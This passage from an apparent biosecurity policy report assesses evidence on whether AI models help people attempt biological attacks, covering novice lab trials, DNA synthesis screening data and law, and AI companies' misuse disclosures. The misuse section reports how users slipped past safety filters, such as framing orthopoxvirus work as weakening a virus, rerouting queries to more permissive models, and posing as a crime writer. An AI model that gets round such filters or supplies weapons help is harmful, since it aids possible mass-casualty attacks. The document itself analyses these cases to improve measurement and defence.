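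The trial only partly tested even the laboratory link. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind, which probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But success was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice online, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could continue for years. We can't tell from the trial which set of differences matters more.

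Even a perfect trial would leave the size of the risk unknown. It might show that a model doubles the chance of laboratory success, but not how many people attempt an attack or what happens to them at the other stages.

### Why the same models did better on screen

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

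The overall multiple is higher than the largest gain the study describes on any single test, which is about fourfold, on a test about human pathogens. An average gain can't exceed the largest one, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the assisted novices were still wrong about five times in six.

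People also often compare the bench trials with Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. The control group's plans reportedly scored 25%, while those written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%. However, the groups were small, and Amazon's much larger exercise found no material gain for biology.

Zhang's participants used much the same models as Active Site's, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models can't explain the gap between on-screen and laboratory results. Safety filters can't explain it either, because Active Site had them switched off.

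How novices use the models probably explains much of this. Experts write the questions in a virology test, and they describe the problem precisely and include the details that matter. A novice may leave out the crucial detail, and can't easily tell a good answer from a confident mistake. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. At Active Site, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a model can comment on a picture of a cell culture. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

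Between the second and the eighth week, participants in the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI grew less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits the view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

However, tacit knowledge alone does not explain the results well. Growing cells is supposed to need a trained eye and hand, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA starts with a choice that people can make entirely on a computer, yet the AI group did slightly worse there than the internet group.

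Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND investigated this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces of DNA. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which had made it look as though a lack of practical skill stopped most of the rest. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group had chosen wrong pieces by their last attempt, and another four had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had a chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

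The models had often given incorrect advice on this choice, so part of the apparent lack of skill was bad information, which better models can fix. If all 60 people who requested any materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is a rough upper limit. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Participants would also still have had to produce the virus, which only 18% managed.

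### How quickly the results age

The models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old. Righetti, who helped run it, writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Hong and colleagues published the results six months later, in February 2026.

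Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. Newer models also cope better with vague or badly worded questions, which is where novices most need help. These improvements are a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial, and to stop treating the 2025 result as reassurance about current models. The larger effect is still a prediction, because Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' advice without having anyone use it in a laboratory. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a bench trial in which novices used that year's models.

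Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what experiment should come next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so a scientist who can supply the hint may gain much more from such an agent than a novice who can't.

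Developers have also begun to build tests closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in reading raw experimental data. OpenAI says real work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, while older tests use tidy pictures chosen for scientific papers. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan the assembly of DNA, and checks the plans in a simulator. It doesn't measure whether the plans would improve results at the bench, because a simulator can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling. Such tests may come closer to laboratory work than older ones, but they can't show how much a model's results on them still differ from results at the bench.

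Laboratory automation could make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the program for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three real runs. The model got some commands wrong at first but corrected them after seeing the error messages. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the experiment tested only one well-understood procedure. OpenAI has used a similar procedure to study whether a model can improve a laboratory method, partly because everything happens in a single tube. Neither experiment measured how much a person gains from AI, but they do show that software can already replace some of the manual work. A trial in which all participants pipette by hand may therefore understate what AI can do for someone with access to a robot.

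A larger gap is that no public bench trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained scientists. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates on writing protocols, but not on carrying them out. A null result for novices can't substitute for a trial of experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Models may therefore become useful to experts well before they are useful to beginners. However, there are far fewer experts, and some of them need no help.

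Testing experts is difficult because they differ so much that, in a small trial, one group might contain better scientists. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that expert's two results. Righetti adds that success is harder to define when the work is new, that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that dangerous research needs stricter oversight, and wants pilots to start now because of these difficulties.

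Righetti proposes running a large trial with novices about every six months, alongside the cheaper tests that companies can run on each model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than some question sets cost to develop. Staff time was a tighter constraint than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Regular trials would at least show whether the completion rate was rising, which nobody can learn from attempts made in secret.

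Even at that pace, the results would usually arrive after the model was already in use. Righetti thinks this delay is tolerable if the company can tighten its safeguards later and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. Waiting doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take it back if the results are bad.

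## Flagged DNA orders as a signal

Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory. Someone working in secret would have to find their own materials, and might buy some from a company that keeps records. Biologists often order DNA this way. They send a provider a sequence, written as a string of letters that stand for nucleotides, and the provider makes the molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, providers check both the sequence and the customer.

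Even if an experiment fails and leaves no trace, any DNA order placed for it leaves a dated record with the supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which experts saw screening as a way to raise the chance of detecting misuse and to give companies a clear route for reporting it. Flagged orders might therefore reveal some attempts before they reach the laboratory.

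### From an order to a report

Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 DNA providers and related organisations in autumn 2023. No two companies screened in exactly the same way, but most followed similar steps:

1. The company checks the customer's identity and connection to an organisation with a legitimate use for DNA. Some companies do this before they accept any order. A customer flag can be trivial or serious. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?* contrasts an accidental error in an address with a buyer whom a government has barred.
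2. Software compares the sequence with a database of known ones. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", meaning one associated with a dangerous organism or toxin, the software flags the order. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls this the "best match" approach.
3. A specialist reviews the match and may decide it is a false alarm. Some sequences meet the definition of concern but pose no known risk, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) notes.
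4. If the specialist is still concerned, the company asks the customer about the intended use, safety arrangements and any export licence.
5. The company fills or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.

A sequence match, a refused order and a police report are therefore different signals. A match shows only that the DNA resembles something on a list. Kane and Parker found that a large share of flags came from import and export rules, which can require a licence simply because of where an order is going. A company may refuse an order because the customer lacks the right paperwork. A police report is usually a stronger sign of suspicion, but the interviewed companies seldom reported anyone, and some didn't know how to.

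Even when a provider reports an order to the authorities, that doesn't establish that the customer meant harm. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, providers have to detect suspicious orders, and governments have to find out whether a bad actor is behind them. The most informative number would be how many investigations confirmed a malicious order, but a provider can't supply that alone.

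### The missing figures

No DNA provider appears to publish regular figures on how many orders it receives, flags, refuses and reports. Nor do three organisations that might be expected to collect such figures: the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade body whose members follow a common screening protocol; the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which keeps a map of the world's providers; and SecureDNA, which offers providers a screening system.

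Published accounts mostly describe the problem of false alarms without measuring it. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, wrote from experience at the provider Twist Bioscience that sequence screening had a high false-positive rate and that interpreting the results generally took someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. They also said customer checks produced many false alarms, but gave no rate for either type of screening.

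Companies have commercial reasons not to publish more. Sequences may reveal customers' unpublished research, and order totals may reveal how much business a provider does. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* explains that SecureDNA protects customers by scrambling each sequence so that it can check for matches without reading the order. The provider then decides what to do about a match, so SecureDNA may never learn whether it was a false alarm.

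Security is another reason. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, includes a goal for 2030 of keeping policies and disclosures vague enough that an attacker couldn't use them to find the companies most likely to fill a dangerous order. This is a good argument against publishing each company's results, but a much weaker one against publishing a single yearly total for all of them.

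### Why most flags are innocent

Since there are no real figures, this example uses invented ones. Suppose providers receive a million orders in a year and ten are malicious. Screening flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the innocent orders. Reviewers then clear 99% of the flagged innocent orders and none of the malicious ones.

| Stage | Innocent orders | Malicious orders | Share that is malicious |
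|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Flagged | About 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Still flagged after review | About 100 | 9 | 8% |

The software correctly classifies 99% of innocent orders and 90% of malicious ones, but only about 1 in 1,100 of the orders it flags is malicious. Review raises this to about 1 in 12. Orders still flagged after review are well worth investigating, but most are not attempted attacks.

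The true rate of malicious orders may also be far lower than ten in a million. If it were one in a million, fewer than 1% of the flags left after review would be for malicious orders.

This many false alarms can also make a warning system less useful. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme that monitors city air for biological weapons. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, which undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

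On the same figures, a count of flags would be a poor measure of changes in the threat. Suppose AI doubled the number of malicious orders to 20, and screening caught 18 of them. The number of flags would rise from about 10,009 to 10,018, but chance alone would typically move it by about 100 a year. The number left after review would rise from 109 to 118, with typical chance variation of about 10 a year. Even using the reviewed count, analysts would need about 11 years of data before the doubling and 11 years after it for the rise to stand out.

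If investigators could establish which of the reviewed flags were real, the count of real flags would go from 9 to 18, and analysts could typically detect that doubling with less than two years of data before and after it. Following up about a hundred orders a year would therefore improve the signal far more than counting ten thousand flags.

### When the rules change and the threat does not

Changes in screening can easily affect the number of flags more than changes in the threat do. If providers adopted a stricter rule that flagged 1.5% of innocent orders instead of 1%, the number of flags left after review would rise from 109 to about 159. That is more than five times the rise that would result if malicious orders doubled. Reviewers could cause an equally large rise by being slightly more cautious and clearing 98.5% of innocent flags instead of 99%.

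*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the US government's 2024 screening framework. The first applied to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides and to listed organisms and toxins. The second, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum length to 50 nucleotides and added other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Both changes would have brought more orders under screening, so flags would probably have risen even if customers had ordered the same DNA as before.

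Companies also changed at different times. When Kane and Parker did their interviews, some providers had already gone well beyond the 200-nucleotide standard. An industry-wide count of flagged orders would therefore rise gradually as the others followed, and someone who didn't know why could mistake the rise for a growing threat.

Flags don't mean the same thing even at companies that follow the same rules. For *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, four developers of screening software ran their tools on sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. The tools took different approaches and gave some conflicting results, which the developers had to discuss, partly because it was unclear how the legal controls applied to particular sequences. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, companies also compile their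 own lists of sequences of concern. A provider that switched software might therefore report a sudden jump in flags.

AI can increase the number of flagged orders through lawful research. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* points out that reviewers find it especially hard to judge an engineered sequence that matches no known organism, such as one designed with machine learning. As scientists order more of these sequences, reviewers may have more cases they can't resolve. The rise would coincide with the release of better models, and it could look like evidence of AI-enabled misuse even if every customer were honest.

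### How flagged orders fare as precursors

An order for dangerous DNA can be a step towards an attack, but many attacks wouldn't require one. Ricin, the most common agent in START's database, comes from a plant. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*). Even with perfect screening, flagged orders could therefore reveal only part of the problem.

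The share of orders that providers screen is also hard to estimate. According to IFP's report, the IGSC has come to include roughly 80% of the industry. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 providers on the IBBIS map have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true if a few large companies sell most of the DNA, and some small companies may screen without saying so. Neither figure gives the probability of detecting a malicious order, because an attacker doesn't choose a provider at random. Tests have also found gaps in screening.

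Some laboratories don't need to order DNA because they have a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes it on site. DNA made this way produces no flag unless the machine checks each job and reports the result.

The lack of data on total orders is just as serious. If a provider reported 500 flags one year and 1,000 the next, its sales might also have doubled, leaving the rate unchanged. Counting orders also doesn't show how many people placed them. A researcher may place hundreds of orders for one project, and a person refused by one company may try another. IGSC members alert one another to orders that cause significant concern, but adding up the companies' refusals would still count that person twice if both companies refused.

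Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a flagged order would have led to a catastrophe. A buyer whose order goes through still has to succeed in the laboratory and at every later stage. If the provider refuses the order, investigators may never learn whether the buyer had a workable plan.

Finally, an order contains a sequence, a name, an address and a payment, but nothing about how the customer decided what to buy. The customer might have used a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague's advice. Investigators would need the customer's computer or the AI company's records to find out, and even then they would struggle to tell whether the customer would have placed the same order without AI.

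### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States has just gone furthest towards compulsory reporting. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, summarises in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

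The new policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says these include screening records and interactions with customers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The policy also directs NIST to standardise the reporting procedures and deadlines. The government had already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders in its 2024 framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) told companies to contact, where appropriate, a coordinator at the nearest FBI field office.

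These duties take full effect only in October 2027. Reports will probably increase sharply then, because screeners will automatically report orders that companies used to handle themselves. An FBI analyst comparing 2028 with 2025 might see a large rise in reports of suspicious orders that was due entirely to the policy.

The policy also leaves parts of the market uncovered. Private laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to use certified suppliers, and an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Gronvall notes that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. NIST's work depends on funding that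 Drew Endy of Stanford University considers uncertain.

As NTI and CITI Program describe it, the policy requires reports to the authorities but not a shared dataset for research. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer to requiring one. It would cover every provider that sells to people in the United States, whoever funds the buyer. Providers would have to be able to submit privacy-protected information about potentially dangerous orders to a common system for detecting related orders placed with different companies. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation would run the system.

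But the bill is designed to catch buyers rather than to measure a trend. The yearly report to Congress would have to include the number of providers that had passed verification, but not the number of orders they had flagged, refused or reported. Lawmakers could easily add a requirement for those totals. Congress has not passed the bill or its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two early in the next Congress.

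The European Union's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would impose a broader obligation. It would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). National authorities would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Adoption is expected in 2027. Until then, no EU-wide law requires providers to screen all their orders or to pool the ones they flag. Export controls still apply, and a German provider told Kane and Parker that the authorities audit it, sometimes without warning.

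The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance. DSIT, the government's science department, set baseline expectations for providers, customers and benchtop equipment in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Mehta and Hopkins point out that Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition to enforce it. A British provider could ignore the guidance and decline to record, report or pool its flags without breaking any rule except where export-control law applied.

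### What a pooled dataset would need

Pooling flagged orders across companies could make up for the small numbers at each one, but adding up today's flags would combine different definitions, rules and levels of caution. To inform an uplift evaluation, a dataset would have to be designed for that purpose from the start.

A dataset of flagged DNA orders would need the total number of orders, with separate counts of customer flags, sequence matches, refusals and reports. It should also count people whom companies turned away before they could submit a sequence. If an evaluation shows that AI helps novices, we should expect more attempts by people without a laboratory. Those people are the most likely to fail customer screening, so a dataset that started with sequence matches would miss them.

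Diggans and Leproust proposed that a trusted third party host shared data to detect related orders. To protect companies, the system wouldn't disclose the sequences, any company's total volume, or its decisions about what to make. A trend analysis doesn't need the sequences, but it does need the volumes and decisions. The third party could collect these confidentially and publish only yearly totals across all participating companies. It would also have to recognise the same customer at several companies, perhaps by matching scrambled identifiers, to avoid counting one persistent buyer as several.

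Analysts would need to hold the screening rules constant. They could follow the same group of providers and run the old and new rules side by side for a year or more. Better still, providers could apply the current rules to old orders. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reports that the IGSC's founding members agreed to store records of screening, customers and orders for at least eight years. Members that have done so should still have records from late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Those records may be the only way to measure what orders looked like before people had capable AI models, and companies could soon start deleting them.

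Test orders could provide an estimate of the detection probability. NIST is due to test screeners and suppliers under the new American policy. If its testers placed 200 orders and screening caught 180, the estimated detection probability would be 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to malicious orders that resembled the test orders. The dataset would also have to exclude test orders from its count of suspicious orders, so that a rise in testing isn't mistaken for a rise in misuse.

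The most valuable addition to the dataset would be the outcome of each investigation. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends mandatory reporting whenever a customer fails a legitimacy check. That would give the authorities a much shorter and more useful list than all sequence matches. They would then have to record each case in the dataset as an innocent mistake, a breach of export rules, an attempt to cause harm, or unresolved.

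Screening also changes the behaviour that analysts want to measure. An open letter that HEAL Security reposted asks Congress to require screening and record-keeping, and argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know an order can be traced. If that is right, malicious orders could fall after a new law even if more people wanted to make a weapon. Analysts could separate the two effects by comparing countries that changed their laws at different times, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can make it harder to share information about suspicious orders.

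A dataset with all these features could give a rough idea of how many people are trying. For instance, it might help distinguish the imagined world with 100 secret attempts a year from the one with a single attempt a year. Suppose half of all attempts involve a DNA order, half of those orders go to providers that contribute to the dataset, and screening catches 90% of them. If investigators recognised all of the caught orders as malicious, they would confirm about 22 a year in the first world and about one every four years in the second. A single year without a confirmed case would practically rule out the first world.

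The result depends on those assumptions, particularly the share of malicious orders that reach a participating provider. If that share were 5% instead of half, the first world would produce only about two confirmed cases a year. Ruling out that world with 95% confidence would then take about a year and a half with no confirmed cases, which is still far quicker than waiting for attacks.

A count of confirmed malicious orders would estimate the number of attempts, but not how much AI contributed to them. To check an uplift evaluation against it, the evaluators would first have to state what they expected, such as a rise in confirmed malicious orders from people without laboratory training after a particular model's release. Investigators would then have to ask in each confirmed case whether the buyer had used an AI model, and for what. With only a few cases and several new models a year, analysts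 would struggle to link a rise to any one model. They could show fairly quickly that a prediction of dozens of additional attempts a year was wrong, but a prediction of only a few more would be very hard to check.

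## Misuse attempts detected by AI companies and police

Unlike a DNA order, an AI company's records may contain the buyer's whole conversation with a chatbot, including any complaints about failed experiments. Police who arrest a plotter may find the same conversation on the plotter's phone. These records are the most direct evidence of AI's role in an attempt, but companies and police have published very few of them.

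### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One chapter describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform for this purpose.

All five cases involve working scientists who reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company withholds the names of the countries and institutions and says it isn't claiming that the scientists intended harm.

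| Research | Claude models | How Anthropic noticed | Help given, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus | Not named | A filter blocked a request | None with the blocked request, but later editing of research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Not explained | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses | Opus 5 | Not explained, but logins matched a banned network | A complete grant application in about an hour |
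| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins | Not named | Not explained | Help with building the catalogue and design software |
| Redesigning other toxins | Not named | Not explained | Help with design work and progress reports |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that would affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because the work was planned at a military institute. It found an unofficial platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists.

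The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks that the plan was at a very early stage but that the research group probably had the virus in its laboratory. The third case concerned the group of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude drafted everything from the central hypothesis to the statistics, and the filters did not block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

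The last two cases involved toxins, and the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were scientists studying new compounds, mostly for medical purposes.

None of the five used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company sees the bird flu case as evidence that its filters push such researchers towards weaker models. That is plausible, but the report doesn't describe any blocked attempts by this researcher to use a stronger model.

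News coverage made the filters sound more effective than they were. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) both suggest that the company stopped the work. The filter blocked the original requests in the first case, but the conversations in the other four continued until Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (Ortutay, 2026), so it had a commercial interest in how people read the report, although stories about dangerous customers could have helped or hurt the company.

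### The sweep that found mostly civilian science

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", but some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the 35 or so efforts was a weapons project. If there were 35 and most were ordinary, at most 17 had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's article for CNN, however, described all of them as having potentially concerning activity. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further and reported that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons.

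The sweep is still a better basis for measurement than the five cases. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so their number doesn't measure how common such research is. The sweep covers a fixed period, and the company could repeat it every month using the same rules. A count of 35 has a random error of about 17%, so a doubling would probably be detectable within a single month.

But the number would probably rise anyway, as more scientists find the models useful. Anthropic would need to publish a separate count of worrying efforts, with a fixed definition of "worrying", and the total number of biology users for comparison.

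Anthropic has far more data on hacking. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study. With hundreds of cases, analysts can compare techniques and look for changes over time.

### Why a banned account is a poor precursor

An account is part of preparations for an attack only if someone connected with it wants to cause harm, and Anthropic can't tell whether that is true of any of the five. The company argues that capable actors disguise weapons work as ordinary research, and that even the scientists involved may not know its purpose, as in the Soviet programme. Such concealment has happened, but it makes suspicions about an account very hard to test, because a conversation about a vaccine may look the same whether or not someone else plans to misuse the results.

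The filters also affect which cases the company sees. The chikungunya investigation started with a blocked request, but the filters did not flag the orthopoxvirus application. As with DNA screening, changing the filters would change the number of cases detected even if scientists kept asking the same questions.

The number of accounts also does not measure how many people are involved. The account in the orthopoxvirus case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of these customers wrote the grant application. In other cases, one person may have several accounts.

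People can also take their questions to another company. The developer of the chikungunya platform changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models, and used Claude to write much of the code. In Anthropic's records, this could look like a fall in misuse. The other company might see a rise, but nobody would notice the switch unless the two compared records. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation.

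When a ban works, the company stops learning about the user. Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case in May, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic recognised the operator's later activity and learned from it that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Most of these records will therefore end before anyone knows what the person would have done, though this isn't a reason to let suspicious users continue.

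Even if all these problems were solved, the five cases would be a poor check on many uplift evaluations, because the actors were trained scientists with institutional backing and many of the evaluations concern novices. A virologist can write a grant application without AI, so Claude may only have saved time.

Anthropic's estimate of how much its models helped also depends partly on its evaluations. The company examined the bird flu conversations in detail and judged the help to be limited. It then supported this judgement by pointing out that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't do expert-level biology research, but evidence from real use ought to test that kind of claim. Outside biologists could make their own estimates by reading the same conversations without knowing which model was involved.

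### What conversations can reveal that other records cannot

Chat records have an advantage over DNA orders and hospital reports because they can show how a project develops. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's view that someone would need to question a model repeatedly over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. That would give the company many chances to notice the attempt.

If a project takes 100 conversations and a filter has an independent 3% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a filter that doesn't recognise a project as dangerous in the first conversation may well miss it in the next 99. The real chance of detection could be close to 3% or close to 95%, depending on why the filter misses conversations.

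Conversations with AI models might even reveal failed laboratory work, which almost nothing else does. Another chapter of Anthropic's report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to help develop guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Someone whose biological experiment failed might do the same. AI could therefore make some failed attempts more visible than they were when people worked from books, provided the model's developer keeps and reviews records of conversations.

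Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. If it kept a list of the cases each source found, it could compare the lists to estimate how many cases it misses.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish regular figures on biological misuse. OpenAI does publish reports on other kinds of misuse, including romance scams in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations. If Anthropic is right that its disclosure was the first, OpenAI's earlier reports contained no biological cases.

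The best-known evidence about ChatGPT comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s July 2026 investigation of hundreds of users who had asked it about poisons and biological weapons, summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but reportedly did not notify the authorities.

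Other accounts repeat that last point, but they all rely on the *Journal*, so they aren't independent confirmation. One of them, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, says that OpenAI reported none of the incidents and had no legal duty to do so. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it refers such conversations to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. Both statements can be true if OpenAI decided that none of these users posed such a danger, but outsiders can't check that decision.

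"Hundreds of users" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were merely curious. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in questions about biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. More people may have wanted to make weapons, but a better chatbot attracts more users and more people who want to see what it will say. OpenAI may also have been searching more thoroughly for these questions.

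Researchers and reporters testing chatbots can produce the same warning signs as people attempting misuse. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tested chatbots while posing as a crime writer. The newspaper's reporters also tried to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. A company that counts suspicious conversations will include these tests unless it can identify who is running them.

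Public incident databases don't solve the problem. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers hundreds of users from the same investigation. Counting entries would therefore reflect the number of news stories better than the number of users.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada about eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). It did not refer her to the police. The case did not involve biology, but it shows that a company can notice a dangerous person and then lose track of them. To judge how well such a ban predicts violence, we would also need to know how many people banned by OpenAI for similar reasons never hurt anyone.

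### The ricin case in Gujarat

Arrests reveal more about intent, because police can search homes and question people. In the most important recent case, the Anti-Terrorism Squad of Gujarat state, India, intercepted a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad in his car on 7 November 2025. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reports that officers acted on a confidential tip-off and found three pistols, 30 cartridges and about four litres of castor oil. They suspected him of trying to make ricin, which comes from castor beans, at his home and restaurant.

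Information on the doctor's phone led the police to two younger men, who had allegedly scouted locations in Delhi, Ahmedabad and Lucknow. The police said the doctor's handler was a man in Afghanistan who belonged to Islamic State Khorasan Province. They told ThePrint that the weapons were the only direct connection between the doctor and the two younger men.

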